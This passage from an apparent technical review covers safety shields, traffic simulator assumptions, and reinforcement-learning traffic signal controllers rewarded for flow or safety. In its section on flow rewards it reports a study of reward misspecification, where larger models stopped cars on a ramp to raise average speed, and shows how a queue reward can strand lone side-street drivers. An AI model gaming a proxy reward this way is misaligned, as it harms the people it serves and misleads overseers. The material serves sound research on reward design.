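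Bloem and colleagues then put two bugs into a controller. The first made it switch directly from the farm road's green to the highway's, but only when the last car left the farm road at a particular moment. In their test, the shield showed all red for one step instead, and the highway got its green a step late. The second bug left the farm road green while an emergency vehicle approached, and the shield changed that to all red too. Their software generated this shield, which has 41 gates and five memory cells, in a fraction of a second.

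The shield interferes as little as possible. At the first bug, it could instead have kept the farm road green, but then it would have had to intervene again a step later. A conflict monitor would have switched the whole intersection to flashing red.

### What the proof leaves out

The lights in this example have no yellow, so Rule 2 makes the shield turn a green light directly to red whenever an emergency vehicle approaches. On the 45 mph road discussed earlier, every driver within the 284-foot stopping distance would have to brake hard or run the red, making the dilemma zone more than three times as long as with a 3.0-second yellow. Bloem and colleagues were illustrating a method for hardware, not proposing a signal design, but their shield would still do exactly what it was proven to do. On a real street, an engineer would have to rewrite the rule so that a full yellow comes before all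 red.

The intervals in the rule also have to be right. If a shield enforces a 3.0-second yellow at 45 mph without fail, drivers will still be caught in the dilemma zone. If officials shorten the interval in the shield's settings, it will enforce the shorter one just as reliably. The shield prevents the program from cutting the yellow to gain throughput, but it does not check whether the required yellow is long enough.

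Rules that refer to people or vehicles depend on sensor data. The rule against conflicting greens needs only the signal's own display and clock, but a rule that delays the next green until the intersection is empty needs sensors that detect every car and pedestrian. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of any state labelled as a collision but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

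A shield's guarantee also depends on the environment behaving as the model assumes. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller automatically wins the game if the environment does something the model rules out, and from then on the shield blocks nothing. If a model assumed that no car ever exceeds 70 mph, one car at 75 mph could in principle switch off the protection, unless the designer added a fallback such as flashing red.

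No shield can guarantee a crash-free intersection. If the model allows drivers to run the red at any moment, as some do, a crash is possible under any display, even all red, so the controller has no winning strategy. Designers have to assume that drivers obey the signal, limit the safety rule to the lights, or accept some risk. The strongest guarantee for a learned controller is therefore that its lights will always follow the timing rules. This guarantee does not cover whether the rules suit the drivers, which engineers study with braking measurements and crash counts.

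### Lost flexibility, harder training and impossible rules

A shield can make a controller less efficient. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages among buildings, with wind that sometimes pushed it off course. A shield that allowed no risk sent it on the longest route, and it earned a lower final reward. Shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk of a crash within 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and earned more than it did without a shield. In traffic, a rule that fixes the order of phases might reduce efficiency in a similar way. It would prevent the dangerous left-turn sequence described earlier, but also many harmless changes of order.

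Frequent overrides can make training harder. If the program chooses one phase and the shield replaces it with another, training may credit the reward to the wrong phase. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out. Alternatively, the program can rank several actions, and the shield can take the first safe one. In one of the robot tests by Alshiekh and colleagues, only the program that ranked three actions and received no penalty for overrides found the best path.

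A program trained with a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always blocks them. The shield therefore has to stay on after training. If a city tested a controller with its shield and then removed the shield, it would be running an untested system.

Alshiekh and colleagues also show that learning algorithms that normally converge on the best policy still do so with a shield, if the shield's corrections follow fixed rules. *RECREG* (2026) extends this kind of result to a shield that changes during training. Its proof assumes that the program tries every combination of state and action infinitely often, which no finite training run can do.

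No shield can exist if traffic can force the signal to break a rule. Suppose one rule forbids ending the main street's green while a car is within 284 feet of the stop line, and another forbids making anyone on the side street wait more than two minutes. In steady main-street traffic, a suitable gap may never come, and the signal would have to break one of the rules. Koenighofer and colleagues say the practical answer is to relax the requirements. Here, an engineer would probably let the signal end the green after two minutes even with a car approaching, as a maximum green already does.

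### Rules that allow some risk

When absolute safety is impossible, designers can base a shield on probabilities. The usual version allows an action if the controller could still keep the risk of harm within the next h steps at or below a threshold ε. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) presents software that can build such shields, with either a fixed threshold or one relative to the safest action available. The relative version always leaves at least one action. But if the safest action has only a 50 per cent chance of avoiding harm, a relative threshold of 0.95 will also allow an action with a 48 per cent chance. A "shield" in this literature does not always enforce safety. The paper's traffic example, based on earlier work, has no safety rule and balances queues against a penalty for overriding a simulated controller.

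Small risks that are each acceptable can add up. A signal with four phase changes in every 90-second cycle makes about 1.4 million changes a year. A shield that allowed a one-in-a-million risk of a crash at each change would permit an average of 1.4 crashes a year at that intersection.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this weakness cannot be fully fixed. When a rule says something must never happen, one shield can make every policy safe without changing any policy that is already safe. But they show that if the rule allows the event up to a probability limit between zero and one, no shield can do both in some environments.

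A shield cannot always enforce a limit on the probability of harm without interfering with policies that comply. The proof uses a small example in which a controller is equally likely to end up in either of two situations, and in each it can choose a safe action or one that is certain to cause harm. The rule allows a probability of harm of up to 50 per cent, so a policy that takes the harmful action in only one situation complies, but a policy that takes it in both does not. The shield acts on the situation that arises and has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. If it allows the harmful action in both situations, it fails to stop the policy that breaks the rule. If it blocks the action in either situation, it interferes with a policy that complies.

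Heck and colleagues propose shields that stay safe and allow as many policies as they can, but the designer or the order of construction then determines which policies those are. Their result means that a vendor can't, in general, guarantee both that crash risk will stay below a set level and that the shield will never block a compliant controller. It doesn't weaken the shield against conflicting greens, because that rule allows no violations.

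Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the learning program to output, with each action, how much of its remaining risk budget it assigns to each situation that might come next. In the example above, it could assign all the risk to the first situation and none to the second. The shield then uses this split to determine what to allow in each. They prove that such a shield is safe and still permits every safe policy.

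Their shield also doesn't require the true probabilities in advance. It uses sampled data to estimate a range for each one and protects against the worst values in those ranges. The guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, and the shield becomes less restrictive as data accumulate. In their experiments, shields built from a single best estimate of each probability could violate the safety limit.

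*ProSh* (2025) shows how much an inaccurate risk estimate can matter. If Δ is the largest error in the estimated risk, the expected cost under its shield is at most

d + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, this is d + 102Δ. If the limit d is 0.01, an error Δ of 0.001 raises the guaranteed maximum to 0.112, about eleven times the limit. The actual cost may be much lower.

If 100,000 early switches produce no crash, a penalty assigns them zero risk. But at 95 per cent confidence, the same data are compatible with up to about 30 crashes per million switches, and a cautious shield built from the data would have to be designed for that rate. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about 3 million early switches without a crash. A single intersection takes about two years to make that many phase changes of all kinds. No city is likely to run such an experiment on its streets, so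 the data would have to come from a simulator, and the guarantee would apply only to simulated drivers.

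## How traffic simulators represent drivers, yellow lights and crashes

Simulated drivers follow programmed rules, and SUMO's default rules prevent nearly all collisions. A default run without crashes is therefore weak evidence that a learned controller is safe, because even a badly designed controller would probably cause very few. To study crashes or red-light running, researchers have to make the drivers careless, and the number of crashes then depends heavily on how careless they are.

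### Why simulated cars rarely collide

SUMO recalculates every car's speed at each time step, normally once a second. SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* describes the default driver model, based on work by Stefan Krauß, in which each car goes as fast as it can while keeping "perfect safety". The car must always be able to avoid hitting the one in front if that car brakes. In simplified form, with both cars braking at the same rate b, this means

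vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ s + u²/(2b)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, s is the gap between them, and τ is the time gap the driver wants to keep, one second by default. The left side has the same form as the stopping distance used to calculate the length of the yellow light. If a car is 20 metres behind another moving at 10 m/s, and b is 3 m/s², its highest permitted speed is about 12 m/s.

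Real drivers often follow more closely than this or look away from the road. SUMO has a setting for driver imperfection, but in this model it only slows cars below the safe speed. CityFlow, a faster simulator built for reinforcement learning, uses a modified version of the same model. RESCO, a benchmark for learned signal control, runs only on SUMO, so its default drivers are just as careful.

*LibSignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2022) lists 21 signal control methods, 11 first tested in SUMO and 10 in CityFlow. The main results for all 21 were measures of traffic flow, such as travel time and queue length, rather than safety. Mei and colleagues also found that the same method could perform differently in the two simulators, even after they calibrated one against the other.

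### Crashes that go unrecorded

SUMO registers a collision when the gap between two cars on the same stretch of road falls below a minimum, 2.5 metres by default, even if the cars never touch. According to SUMO's *Safety*, the program doesn't check for collisions inside an intersection unless the user turns on an option. By default, SUMO therefore doesn't record right-angle crashes there, the kind that red clearance time should prevent.

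When SUMO registers a collision between two vehicles, it moves the rear one ahead to the next road on its route, so traffic does not wait behind a wreck unless the user sets a stopping time. A reward based on queues could even rise slightly, because the crash removes a car from the queue. This hardly matters while collisions are rare, but anyone who makes the drivers careless should change this setting too. A collision with a pedestrian only produces a warning.

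### What simulated drivers do at a yellow

According to SUMO's *Traffic Lights*, drivers far enough from a yellow light slow down, and the rest carry on. Drivers' speeds vary, since about 95 per cent of cars aim for between 80 and 120 per cent of the limit, but two drivers with identical cars, speeds and distances will make the same choice. At the Florida intersection described earlier, drivers four seconds away were about as likely to stop as to go. SUMO's default drivers are therefore less likely to split, with one braking and the next carrying on.

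Simulated drivers also respond differently from real ones to a yellow that is too short. A real driver in the dilemma zone may run the red, but a SUMO driver will brake as hard as necessary to avoid it, according to SUMO's *Changes from Version 0.19.0 to Version 0.20.0*. SUMO's safety documentation warns that this braking may lead to rear-end collisions. A researcher who counted only red-light violations could therefore miss the harm from a short yellow entirely.

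The simulator's settings also change how long the yellow needs to be. At SUMO's default road speed of 50 km/h (31 mph), the kinematic equation gives a yellow of 3.3 seconds, including one second of reaction time. SUMO's time step normally sets the reaction time, so shortening the step to a tenth of a second for greater precision also makes drivers react almost instantly, and the required yellow falls to 2.4 seconds. If the simulated cars can also brake at 4.5 m/s² instead of the 3 m/s² that engineers assume, it falls to 1.6 seconds. A two-second yellow would leave no dilemma zone in that simulation, but on a real street it would leave one of about 18 metres.

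Users of SUMO have had the opposite problem of vehicles that brake too gently for the yellow. In a mailing-list exchange hosted by the Eclipse Foundation (2022), a user with a three-second yellow kept getting warnings about emergency braking. The suggested remedies included disabling the warning, letting cars drive through the yellow, allowing harder braking, and lengthening the yellow, which is the only one of these that would help on a real street. A reply in the Eclipse Foundation's *Emergency braking on red* (2024) explains that SUMO's yellow times assume braking of at least 3 m/s², and that vehicles with weaker braking may face "a dangerously short yellow phase".

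Vissim, a commercial simulator, has an option in which drivers assume that the yellow will last another two seconds and reconsider at every time step, according to PTV Group's *Editing the driving behavior parameter Signal Control*. Other simulators use different rules, so the same signal timing could produce different amounts of hard braking in them.

### Settings that make drivers break the rules

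Researchers can make SUMO's drivers less careful with a handful of settings for behaviour at intersections:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| jmDriveAfterRedTime | Off | Drivers may enter on red for this many seconds after the light changes |
| jmIgnoreFoeProb | 0 | Chance of ignoring a vehicle that has right of way |
| jmIgnoreFoeSpeed | 0 m/s | Highest speed at which drivers may ignore such a vehicle |
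| jmIgnoreJunctionFoeProb | 0 | Chance of ignoring a vehicle or pedestrian already in the intersection |
| jmTimegapMinor | 1 s | Time gap that drivers leave when they cross ahead of or behind a vehicle with priority |

SUMO makes a new random draw at every time step to decide whether a driver ignores another vehicle, so the chance over a whole approach is higher than the configured value. With a 10 per cent chance per step and one-second steps, a driver who approaches for five seconds has a 41 per cent chance of ignoring the other vehicle at least once. With steps of a tenth of a second, the chance is over 99 per cent.

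Researchers can choose driver settings that produce collisions, as Du and colleagues did with the careless drivers in *SafeLight*, and compare controllers under the same conditions. The crash totals can't predict those of a real city unless the settings also match real drivers. Even the ranking of two controllers could change if real drivers make different mistakes from the simulated ones.

### Yellow times in research tools

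The kinematic equation also gives the highest speed for which a yellow is long enough, v = 2a(Y − t). This speed is convenient for comparing the tools, since many of them use one default yellow duration regardless of the road's speed.

SUMO calculates the length of a yellow light from the fastest road entering the intersection. According to a comment in its source code, the values for speeds up to 70 km/h follow German regulations. SUMO-RL, a package that connects SUMO to learning programs, defaults to two seconds in its *Sumo Environment*. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* lists the same value for another SUMO environment. An example in OpenDILab's *Reinforcement Learning Environments* uses three seconds, and LibSignal's *Config Settings* use five.

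| Tool | Yellow | Long enough for speeds up to |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO, road at 50 km/h | 3 s | 44 km/h (27 mph) |
| SUMO, road at 60 km/h | 4 s | 66 km/h (41 mph) |
| SUMO, road at 70 km/h | 5 s | 88 km/h (55 mph) |
| SUMO-RL | 2 s | 22 km/h (14 mph) |
| OpenEnv | 2 s | 22 km/h (14 mph) |
| OpenDILab example | 3 s | 44 km/h (27 mph) |
| LibSignal | 5 s | 88 km/h (55 mph) |

SUMO's own yellow times are close to the engineering values, but it rounds down for speeds between those listed, so a 35 mph (56 km/h) street gets 3 seconds of yellow when it needs 3.6. The two-second default in SUMO-RL and OpenEnv is far too short for any ordinary main street. CityFlow's configuration file has no yellow setting, so yellow must be set in the road network file or by the software that runs the simulation, such as LibSignal.

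Simulations often leave out red clearance. At 50 km/h, the 80-foot intersection from the earlier example needs 2.2 seconds of it. SUMO adds none by default, although its option for American-style signals adds two seconds. According to SUMO-RL's *Traffic Signal*, the package does not support all-red phases. Omitting them does little visible harm in SUMO, because default drivers wait for any car already in the intersection to leave, even if their own light is green, so red clearance only adds delay.

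Other default timings are also short. SUMO-RL's minimum green is five seconds, while FHWA's typical range for a major street starts at seven. SUMO's pedestrian crossings have a minimum green of four seconds and a clearance time of five seconds by default, but under the American calculation, pedestrians crossing a 60-foot street should get 24 seconds.

In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) simulated a grid of nine intersections modelled on central Athens. Every phase change includes a fixed five seconds of yellow and all-red. They say this ensures that departing vehicles never meet newly conflicting traffic, but on a real street that would depend on vehicle speeds and the width of the intersection. At 50 km/h, the example 80-foot-wide intersection needs 5.5 seconds of yellow and all-red. The reward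 includes only average speed and queue length, so safety depends entirely on the fixed interval and the list of permitted phases.

Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained a controller for an intersection on one of Kuwait City's main roads. The controller chooses only how long each green lasts, between 15 and 60 seconds, while the order of phases and the three-second yellow stay fixed. Average delay was 46 per cent lower than under fixed timing and 34 per cent lower than under a simple actuated controller. All three controllers had the same yellow, so it favoured none of them in the comparison. But a three-second yellow is long enough only for speeds up to 44 km/h, and traffic on a road with four lanes in each direction may well go faster. Alsaqabi acknowledges that the simulation assumes full compliance with the signal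 and leaves out red-light running.

### Whether the simulation rewards a short yellow

In SUMO-RL, LibSignal and both of these studies, the experimenter sets the length of the yellow light, so the program can't increase its reward by shortening it, but the chosen length still affects what the program learns. SUMO-RL allows two seconds per phase change, 3.5 seconds less than the 80-foot intersection needs at 50 km/h. With four changes in a 90-second cycle, the shorter time frees 14 seconds, about 16 per cent of the cycle, though the real gain is smaller because drivers use part of the yellow.

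Switching therefore takes unrealistically little time in training, and the program may learn to do it too often. On a street with proper clearance intervals, the same policy would waste more time and show drivers more yellows. On slow roads, LibSignal instead overstates the time lost to switching. Its program acts every ten seconds and each change includes five seconds of yellow, so switching at every decision would leave the signal yellow half the time.

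If a designer let the program choose the length of the yellow light, a throughput reward would favour a short one. Nobody in the simulation can be hurt, so the only penalty would be the small amount of time that cars lose by braking hard. To teach the program that a short yellow is dangerous, designers have to add a measure of danger themselves.

### Near misses as a substitute for crashes

Most such measures are based on traffic conflicts. Time to collision is the time left before two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. For one car following another, it is

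TTC = gap / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front)

Suppose a car braking for a yellow light has slowed to 8 m/s, and the car 9 metres behind it is still doing 14 m/s. The time to collision is 9/(14 − 8) = 1.5 seconds.

The time-to-collision formula can miss danger. If two cars are both travelling at 14 m/s with 5 metres between them, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is undefined. But if the front car starts braking at 3 m/s² and the rear car doesn't respond, they will collide in 1.8 seconds. A modified time to collision that accounts for acceleration would detect this case.

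Post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a shared area and another arriving there, suits crossing paths better than time to collision. If a left-turning car clears the oncoming lane 1.2 seconds before an oncoming car reaches the same spot, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. This is the gap that actually occurred, whereas time to collision is a projection that assumes nobody reacts.

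A conflict count is the number of events in which one of these measures falls below a threshold. SUMO can calculate such measures as it runs, and separate software can extract conflicts from recorded vehicle paths. Each conflict adds one to the count, however far the measure falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a controller that raises a time to collision from 1.4 to 1.6 seconds lowers the count by as much as one that raises it from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds.

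Chan, Nassir and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Preemptive crash risk reduction through a real-time cost-based safety prediction model* by giving each conflict a monetary cost based on the probability of a crash and its likely severity. This cost can be weighed directly against time savings, but its accuracy depends on how well the model estimates the probability of a crash from a near miss.

### Estimating crashes from near misses

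Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to estimate the risk of rare floods, is one way to make that conversion. An analyst takes the closest near miss in each signal cycle and gives it a score of minus its post-encroachment time, so that a score of zero or more means a crash. The next step is to fit a probability distribution to these scores. With one common distribution, the chance of a crash in a cycle is

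P(crash) = 1 − exp(−exp(μ/σ))

where μ is the most common score and σ measures how much the scores vary. If μ is −3 seconds and σ is 0.25, the chance is about 6 in a million per cycle, or roughly two crashes a year with 90-second cycles. If σ is 0.30 instead, the estimate rises to about 16 a year. The estimate is this sensitive because it extends the curve well beyond most of the observed near misses.

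The US Department of Transportation's *Machine Learning Study on Two Signalized Intersections* (2023) describes a controller trained on estimates of this kind for two intersections in Surrey, British Columbia. One version of its reward used the estimated risk of collision. Some fitted distributions have an upper limit below zero, which makes that risk exactly zero, so the reward can't distinguish one apparently safe cycle from another. The other version used a return level, a score that the worst near miss should exceed only rarely, which still differs between such cycles.

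At the first intersection, the number of cycles with a predicted crash risk fell from 103 to 18 with the first reward and to 13 with the second. The same kind of crash model defined the reward and evaluated the result. The fall is good evidence that the program learned to lower the estimated risk, but how well it reflects actual crashes depends on how accurately the model predicts them.

### How well conflicts predict crashes

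The studies that Chan and colleagues review are mostly encouraging. Zheng and colleagues found strong links between conflicts and crashes in several studies. Peesapati and colleagues found post-encroachment time effective when the threshold was low, which makes sense because a low threshold counts only the closest near misses. Fu and Sayed found that crash risk estimated from modified time to collision agreed closely with past crashes.

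These results do not show whether a controller that reduces conflicts will also reduce crashes. As with red-light violations, busy intersections may simply have more conflicts and more crashes. The strongest test would be to change the signal timing at real intersections, measure conflicts, and then wait long enough to compare crashes.

Simulated conflicts should also be checked, because they depend on the driver model as well as the signal. SUMO's default cars never get closer to one another than its safety rule allows, and they never misjudge a gap because the driver is distracted. Before training a controller to avoid simulated conflicts, researchers could compare the number, type and location of these conflicts with those in video from the same intersection. If the simulator produces too few rear-end conflicts at the end of green, for example, the controller will learn to switch too freely.

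## Simulation experiments that put safety in the reward

Since 2020, several research groups have trained signal controllers with rewards that include simulated near misses, collisions or estimated crash risk. They report less danger than under conventional timing, and mostly less delay too. Controllers trained on traffic flow alone cut delay further, but in the studies that counted collisions, they usually caused more of them than fixed timing did.

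### What a flow reward can lead to

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports one of the clearest experiments on rewarding the wrong measure of traffic flow, though it controlled cars rather than signals. In a simulation of a highway with an on-ramp, a program controlled the acceleration of a few automated cars, and the rest followed a model of human driving. The aim was a short average commute, but Pan and colleagues trained the program on a proxy, the average speed of the cars.

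Small neural networks learned to merge the automated cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the ramp. This raised average speed, because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it also raised average commute time, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

The proxy, average speed, can be higher when a car stands still on the ramp than when it merges. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the merge slows all of them to 28 m/s, the average is 28 m/s. If the ramp car stands still and the other 20 continue at 30 m/s, the average is 600/21, or 28.6 m/s.

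The behaviour changed suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, so tests on smaller networks would not have predicted it. Pan and colleagues tried four faulty rewards in their traffic simulations. Three led to worse results on the true objective, each with a similar sudden change. The fourth, which gave too little weight to hard acceleration, did not make results worse.

They also tested three automatic detectors, which compared a policy's actions with those of one that people had approved. On the merging task, the detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

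The experiment did not measure crashes, but it is relevant to signals because a program can raise an average by not serving a few road users.

### Cars and pedestrians left waiting

A signal controller could do the same to a side street. Suppose one car is waiting there while a car arrives on the main street every two seconds. Serving the side street stops the main street for 20 seconds, so ten cars queue. If they leave at one a second while others keep arriving, the queue takes another 20 seconds to clear. The total delay is 200 vehicle-seconds.

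The side-street car adds one vehicle-second of delay for every second it waits. With a queue reward, a decision every second and γ at 0.99, the discounted penalty for leaving it there forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 vehicle-seconds. The discounted penalty for stopping the main street is about 165, so the best policy under this reward is never to serve a lone car. If a second car were waiting, serving the side street would be better. It would also be better if the controller made decisions every five seconds with the same γ, because future delay would then carry more weight.

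A pressure reward has a similar weakness, since a car adds the same amount to it in the third minute of waiting as in the third second. If the reward uses accumulated waiting time instead, each car's contribution grows until the controller serves it. Pedestrians add nothing to any of these rewards unless the designer counts them separately, so only a rule such as a maximum green time guarantees a walk signal.

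Published results are less extreme than this example. In tests by Kwesiga and colleagues, two left turns with little traffic did slightly worse under the reinforcement learning controller than under actuated control, but it still served them.

Averages can also hide stranded traffic from the researchers. Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, compared several flow rewards at a simulated intersection with two phases:

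| Reward | Average travel time | Average wait | Average queue | Vehicles served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 22.6 s | 320.1 s | 79.8 | 381 |
| Queue length | 49.5 s | 9.3 s | 13.6 | 654 |
| Average speed | 41.9 s | 16.7 s | 13.0 | 664 |

The waiting-time reward gave the shortest travel time, so it would rank first on that measure alone, but it also gave by far the longest queue. Its average wait was longer than its average trip, so the travel times probably cover only vehicles that got through. The controller also did badly on waiting time, which it was supposed to reduce, so the result looks more like failed training than a loophole in the reward.

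Mundane and colleagues propose an average-speed reward. It resembles the proxy that failed on the highway ramp, but here it served the most vehicles. For mixed traffic, they multiply each vehicle's speed by its mass, so stopping a 12,000 kg bus lowers the reward 60 times as much as stopping a 200 kg motorcycle from the same speed. This weighting makes sense for emissions, but it gives the least weight to motorcyclists, who are among the people a crash would hurt most.

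They also warn that delay and queue rewards can make signals switch too often, which breaks up groups of moving cars and raises the risk of collisions.

### The first controllers rewarded for safety

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Approach for Improving Safety at Intersections* (2020), Gong, Abdel-Aty and colleagues described what they believed was the first successful adaptive signal system to optimise safety. They simulated one real intersection, using data from Seminole County and the Florida Department of Transportation, and estimated crash risk from current traffic with a predictive model. The controller improved both safety and efficiency compared with the county's signal timing. From the learned policy, they also extracted simple rules that conventional controllers could use.

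Their method keeps safety and flow apart during learning. The program estimates one set of Q-values for flow and another for safety, and combines them only when it chooses a phase. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CFLight*, who later tested the method against their own, rescale both sets before adding them:

Q = b₁ × (Q_flow − min)/(max − min) + b₂ × (Q_safety − min)/(max − min)

The weights b₁ and b₂ are both 0.5 in their version. Rescaling makes the two sets comparable, but it can also remove information about how much delay or risk is at stake. Suppose the minimum and maximum come from the phases available at that moment, and only two are available. One saves a single vehicle-second of delay, and the other prevents several expected conflicts. After rescaling, each phase scores 1 on one measure and 0 on the other, so they tie under equal weights.

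Essa and Sayed published a different design the same year. As Essa (2021) explains in *Real-time Safety and Mobility Optimization of Traffic Signals in a Connected-vehicle Environment*, its reward has no term for delay. It is minus the predicted number of rear-end conflicts, added up over every lane j of every approach i:

r = −Σᵢ Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ

The predictions come from statistical models, which Essa fitted to video from six locations in two Canadian cities, according to Essa's thesis of the same title. One of them gives the expected number of conflicts in a signal cycle as

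E(Y) = V^1.239 × exp(−1.624 + 0.294A − 0.828P + 0.119S)

V is the traffic volume. A is the shock wave area, which grows with the queue's length and duration, and S is the speed at which the queue spreads backwards. P is the platoon ratio, which is higher when more cars arrive on green. Raising P by 0.5 cuts the predicted conflicts by about a third.

This approach predicts conflicts better than counting near misses between simulated cars. Its average error against 54 hours of video was 19 per cent after calibration, compared with 55 per cent for SSAM, a standard program that extracts conflicts from simulated vehicle paths. But that accuracy applies to traffic under existing signals. A trained controller may produce traffic patterns that are rare in the video, on which the model has been tested less.

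At each step, the controller extended the current green or switched to another phase. Essa and Sayed tested it in simulations of two intersections in British Columbia. Compared with actuated control, it reduced conflicts by 49 per cent at one intersection and 37 per cent at the other, and total delay by 12 and 23 per cent respectively.

The reward covers only rear-end conflicts. It does not account for left-turn crashes or pedestrian waiting time, and a controller could in principle reduce rear-end conflicts by holding greens longer while pedestrians wait. Essa lists other conflict types and road users among the topics for future research.

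### Estimated crashes in place of conflicts

Later work in British Columbia replaced the conflict count with a crash estimate. The extreme value controller for two intersections in Surrey had one version rewarded for a lower estimated risk of collision and another for a better return level. The US Department of Transportation compares both with the actuated control that already ran there:

| Change against actuated control | Collision-risk reward | Return-level reward |
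|---|---|---|
| Risky cycles, first intersection | −82% | −87% |
| Risky cycles, second intersection | −84% | −79% |
| Travel time per vehicle | −16% | −7% |
| Number of stops | −32% | −10% |
| Maximum queue | −14% | −16% |

The return-level reward had no clear advantage over the collision-risk reward, although the return level should be the better training signal because it still varies when the estimated risk is zero. Across both intersections, the number of risky cycles fell from 242 to 40 with the collision-risk reward and to 42 with the return-level reward. Travel time improved less than half as much with the return-level reward as with the collision-risk reward.

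This controller and Essa and Sayed's both rely on connected vehicles, which transmit their positions and speeds. With half of the vehicles connected, the extreme value controller reduced estimated crash risk by 43 to 45 per cent. The US Department of Transportation notes that connecting fewer than 20 per cent of vehicles may bring no significant safety benefit.

Reyad (2025) extended this approach in *Advancing intersection safety with adaptive traffic signal control...*. A second controller optimised crash risk and mobility together instead of crash risk alone, and two further designs coordinated a corridor of three signals. Coordination matters because a signal that looks safe by itself may release cars into the back of a queue at the next one. Reyad reports substantially better safety, with mobility maintained or improved.

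### Learning from simulated collisions

CFLight counts collisions directly in SUMO simulations where drivers often ignore cars already in the intersection. Its reward combines the number of collisions and total waiting time with weights of 0.5 each. The controller chooses between phases with permitted left turns and phases with protected ones.

Li and colleagues use counterfactual learning, training the controller on estimates of what would have happened after a different choice. When a collision occurs, the software goes back to the traffic state just before it. A neural network trained on earlier experience then predicts the next state and the reward for each alternative phase. In their example, the actual choice led to two collisions and an alternative with the same waiting time would have led to none, so the alternative scores +2. The controller trains on these predicted outcomes along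 with the real ones.

This gets more information out of each collision, but it still needs collisions. Li and colleagues produced them by giving drivers a 40 per cent chance of ignoring another vehicle in the intersection. Their simulation used half-second time steps, so if SUMO makes a new random draw at every step, a driver who meets another car for two seconds has an 87 per cent chance of ignoring it at least once. On a real street, the controller would have to wait for crashes or learn from near misses.

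Li and colleagues tested CFLight-R, the version with the combined reward, on an artificial intersection and on simulated networks of one, three and eight intersections from Cologne, Germany. The table gives average delay in seconds, followed by the number of collisions.

| Network | Fixed timing | Learner without safety terms | CFLight-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intersection | 31.2 s, 7.6 | 4.2 s, 19.0 | 8.7 s, 2.5 |
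| Cologne, one intersection | 67.3 s, 35.1 | 5.5 s, 40.1 | 20.3 s, 5.3 |
| Cologne, three intersections | 65.9 s, 22.0 | 7.4 s, 30.1 | 15.2 s, 14.1 |
| Cologne, eight intersections | 110.3 s, 47.0 | 5.0 s, 64.3 | 12.3 s, 32.3 |

In all four networks, the learner without safety terms had by far the lowest delay and the most collisions. Similarly, Du and colleagues found in *SafeLight* that a learner trained on delay had more collisions than fixed timing in every setting. CFLight-R had fewer collisions and less delay than fixed timing in every network, but at least twice the delay of the learner without safety terms.

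The paper's headline figure, a 93 per cent reduction in collisions, comes from another version, CFLight-Loss, which puts safety into the formula used to update the neural network. At the artificial intersection, it had 1.3 collisions, compared with 19 for the learner without safety terms. But its average delay was 29.9 seconds, almost as long as under fixed timing, and it served 1,107 vehicles, compared with the other learner's 1,786. Collisions per vehicle served fell by 89 per cent. The safety gain is still large, but the paper's conclusion wrongly pairs it with better traffic efficiency.

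The tests also included earlier ways of accounting for safety. At the single Cologne intersection, the method of Gong and colleagues had 13.1 collisions and a delay of 16.2 seconds. An ordinary weighted reward, without the imagined outcomes, had 20.3 collisions and a delay of 12.6 seconds. CFLight-R, which adds the imagined outcomes to that reward, had 74 per cent fewer collisions and 61 per cent more delay. Its collision count varied widely, with an average of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 4.6, so its lead over the method of Gong and colleagues is less certain than that over the learner without safety terms.

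A constrained algorithm had the most collisions of any learned method in Cologne, at 41.3, with a delay of 44 seconds. At the artificial intersection, it had 13.2 collisions, still more than fixed timing. Treating safety as a constraint doesn't help if training fails to find a policy that satisfies it.

### The price of a collision

Any reward that adds collisions to traffic flow sets an exchange rate between them, even if nobody states it. Nuthakki (2025), in *Safety Prioritized, Reinforcement Learning Enabled, Traffic Flow Optimization In 3D City-Wide Simulation*, built a small city with 46 traffic lights in Unity, a game engine whose simulated physics lets cars collide. The controller mainly adjusted the length of the greens. Its reward included these terms:

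| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| A vehicle passes through an intersection | +0.01 |
| A collision between vehicles | −0.01 |
| A serious collision | −1 |
| Each unit of time stopped | −0.00001 |

The penalty for one serious collision therefore cancels the reward for serving 100 vehicles, and the penalty for an ordinary collision cancels the reward for serving one. If the simulator counts stopped time in seconds, a serious collision is penalised as much as 100,000 seconds of stopped time, or about 28 hours. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $560. The reward prioritises safety, as the paper's title says, only in a simulation where collisions are common.

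In Nuthakki's baseline runs, 879 vehicles had 5,082 collisions with one another, and there were 424 serious collisions. Nuthakki deliberately allowed so many collisions because realistic numbers would have been too small to compare. With 424 serious collisions, the penalties are large enough to influence the policy.

With realistic crash rates, the same weights would produce something close to a throughput reward. At five crashes a year per intersection, the 46 intersections would have one crash about every 38 hours. If each served 1,000 vehicles an hour, the controller would earn about 17,500 points for vehicles served in that time and lose about one point for the crash.

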